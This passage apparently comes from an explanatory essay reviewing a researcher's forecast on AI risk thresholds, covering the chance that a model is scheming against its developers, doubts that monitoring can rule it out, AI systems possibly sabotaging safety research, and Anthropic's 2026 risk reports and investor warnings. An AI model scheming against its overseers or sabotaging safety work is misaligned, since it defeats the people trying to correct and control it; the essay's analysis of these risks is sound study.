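One obstacle was that a developer would have to protect its models from theft by the most capable governments. Another was that a model might be scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers. Even if all the available evidence looked favourable, the researcher expected about a 3% chance of scheming to remain. Reducing 3% to 0.25% takes further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 12, and the researcher doubted that monitoring and restrictions on the model could reliably provide it.

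The researcher estimated that, on optimistic assumptions, earlier AI systems might do the equivalent of six years of the missing safety research. But about five of those years would come from systems so capable that developers would first need strong assurance that the systems weren't sabotaging the research.

Developers could also aim for a less demanding standard, such as a 5% risk. The researcher considered this more achievable but still difficult, and doubted that a company would stop if it failed to meet it, since it could lose its place among the leading developers during a pause of several years. The researcher also thought that a relatively responsible company often shouldn't stop, because it could use its models to reduce the danger from others. A test that can't change a company's decision has no value to that company, so the researcher preferred work that might produce clear evidence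 of danger and persuade other people to act.

Events since then support parts of this forecast, but its four years are not over. Evidence of danger led Anthropic not to release Mythos Preview to everyone, although the company still used the model and trained stronger ones. The 2026 reports also gave METR specific claims to examine, and METR found mistakes in them. But Anthropic's ratings fall well short of demonstrating that the risk is below 0.25%, and the company became less confident between February and August as its models improved.

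Faster progress makes the remaining work harder because developers have less time to study each model before the next one arrives. The Associated Press's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning to investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Companies selling shares have legal reasons to list every serious risk, so the warning isn't a forecast. But in April, when Anthropic still rated the risk from Mythos Preview as very low, it similarly wrote that it would have to make faster progress on its safeguards to keep risks low.
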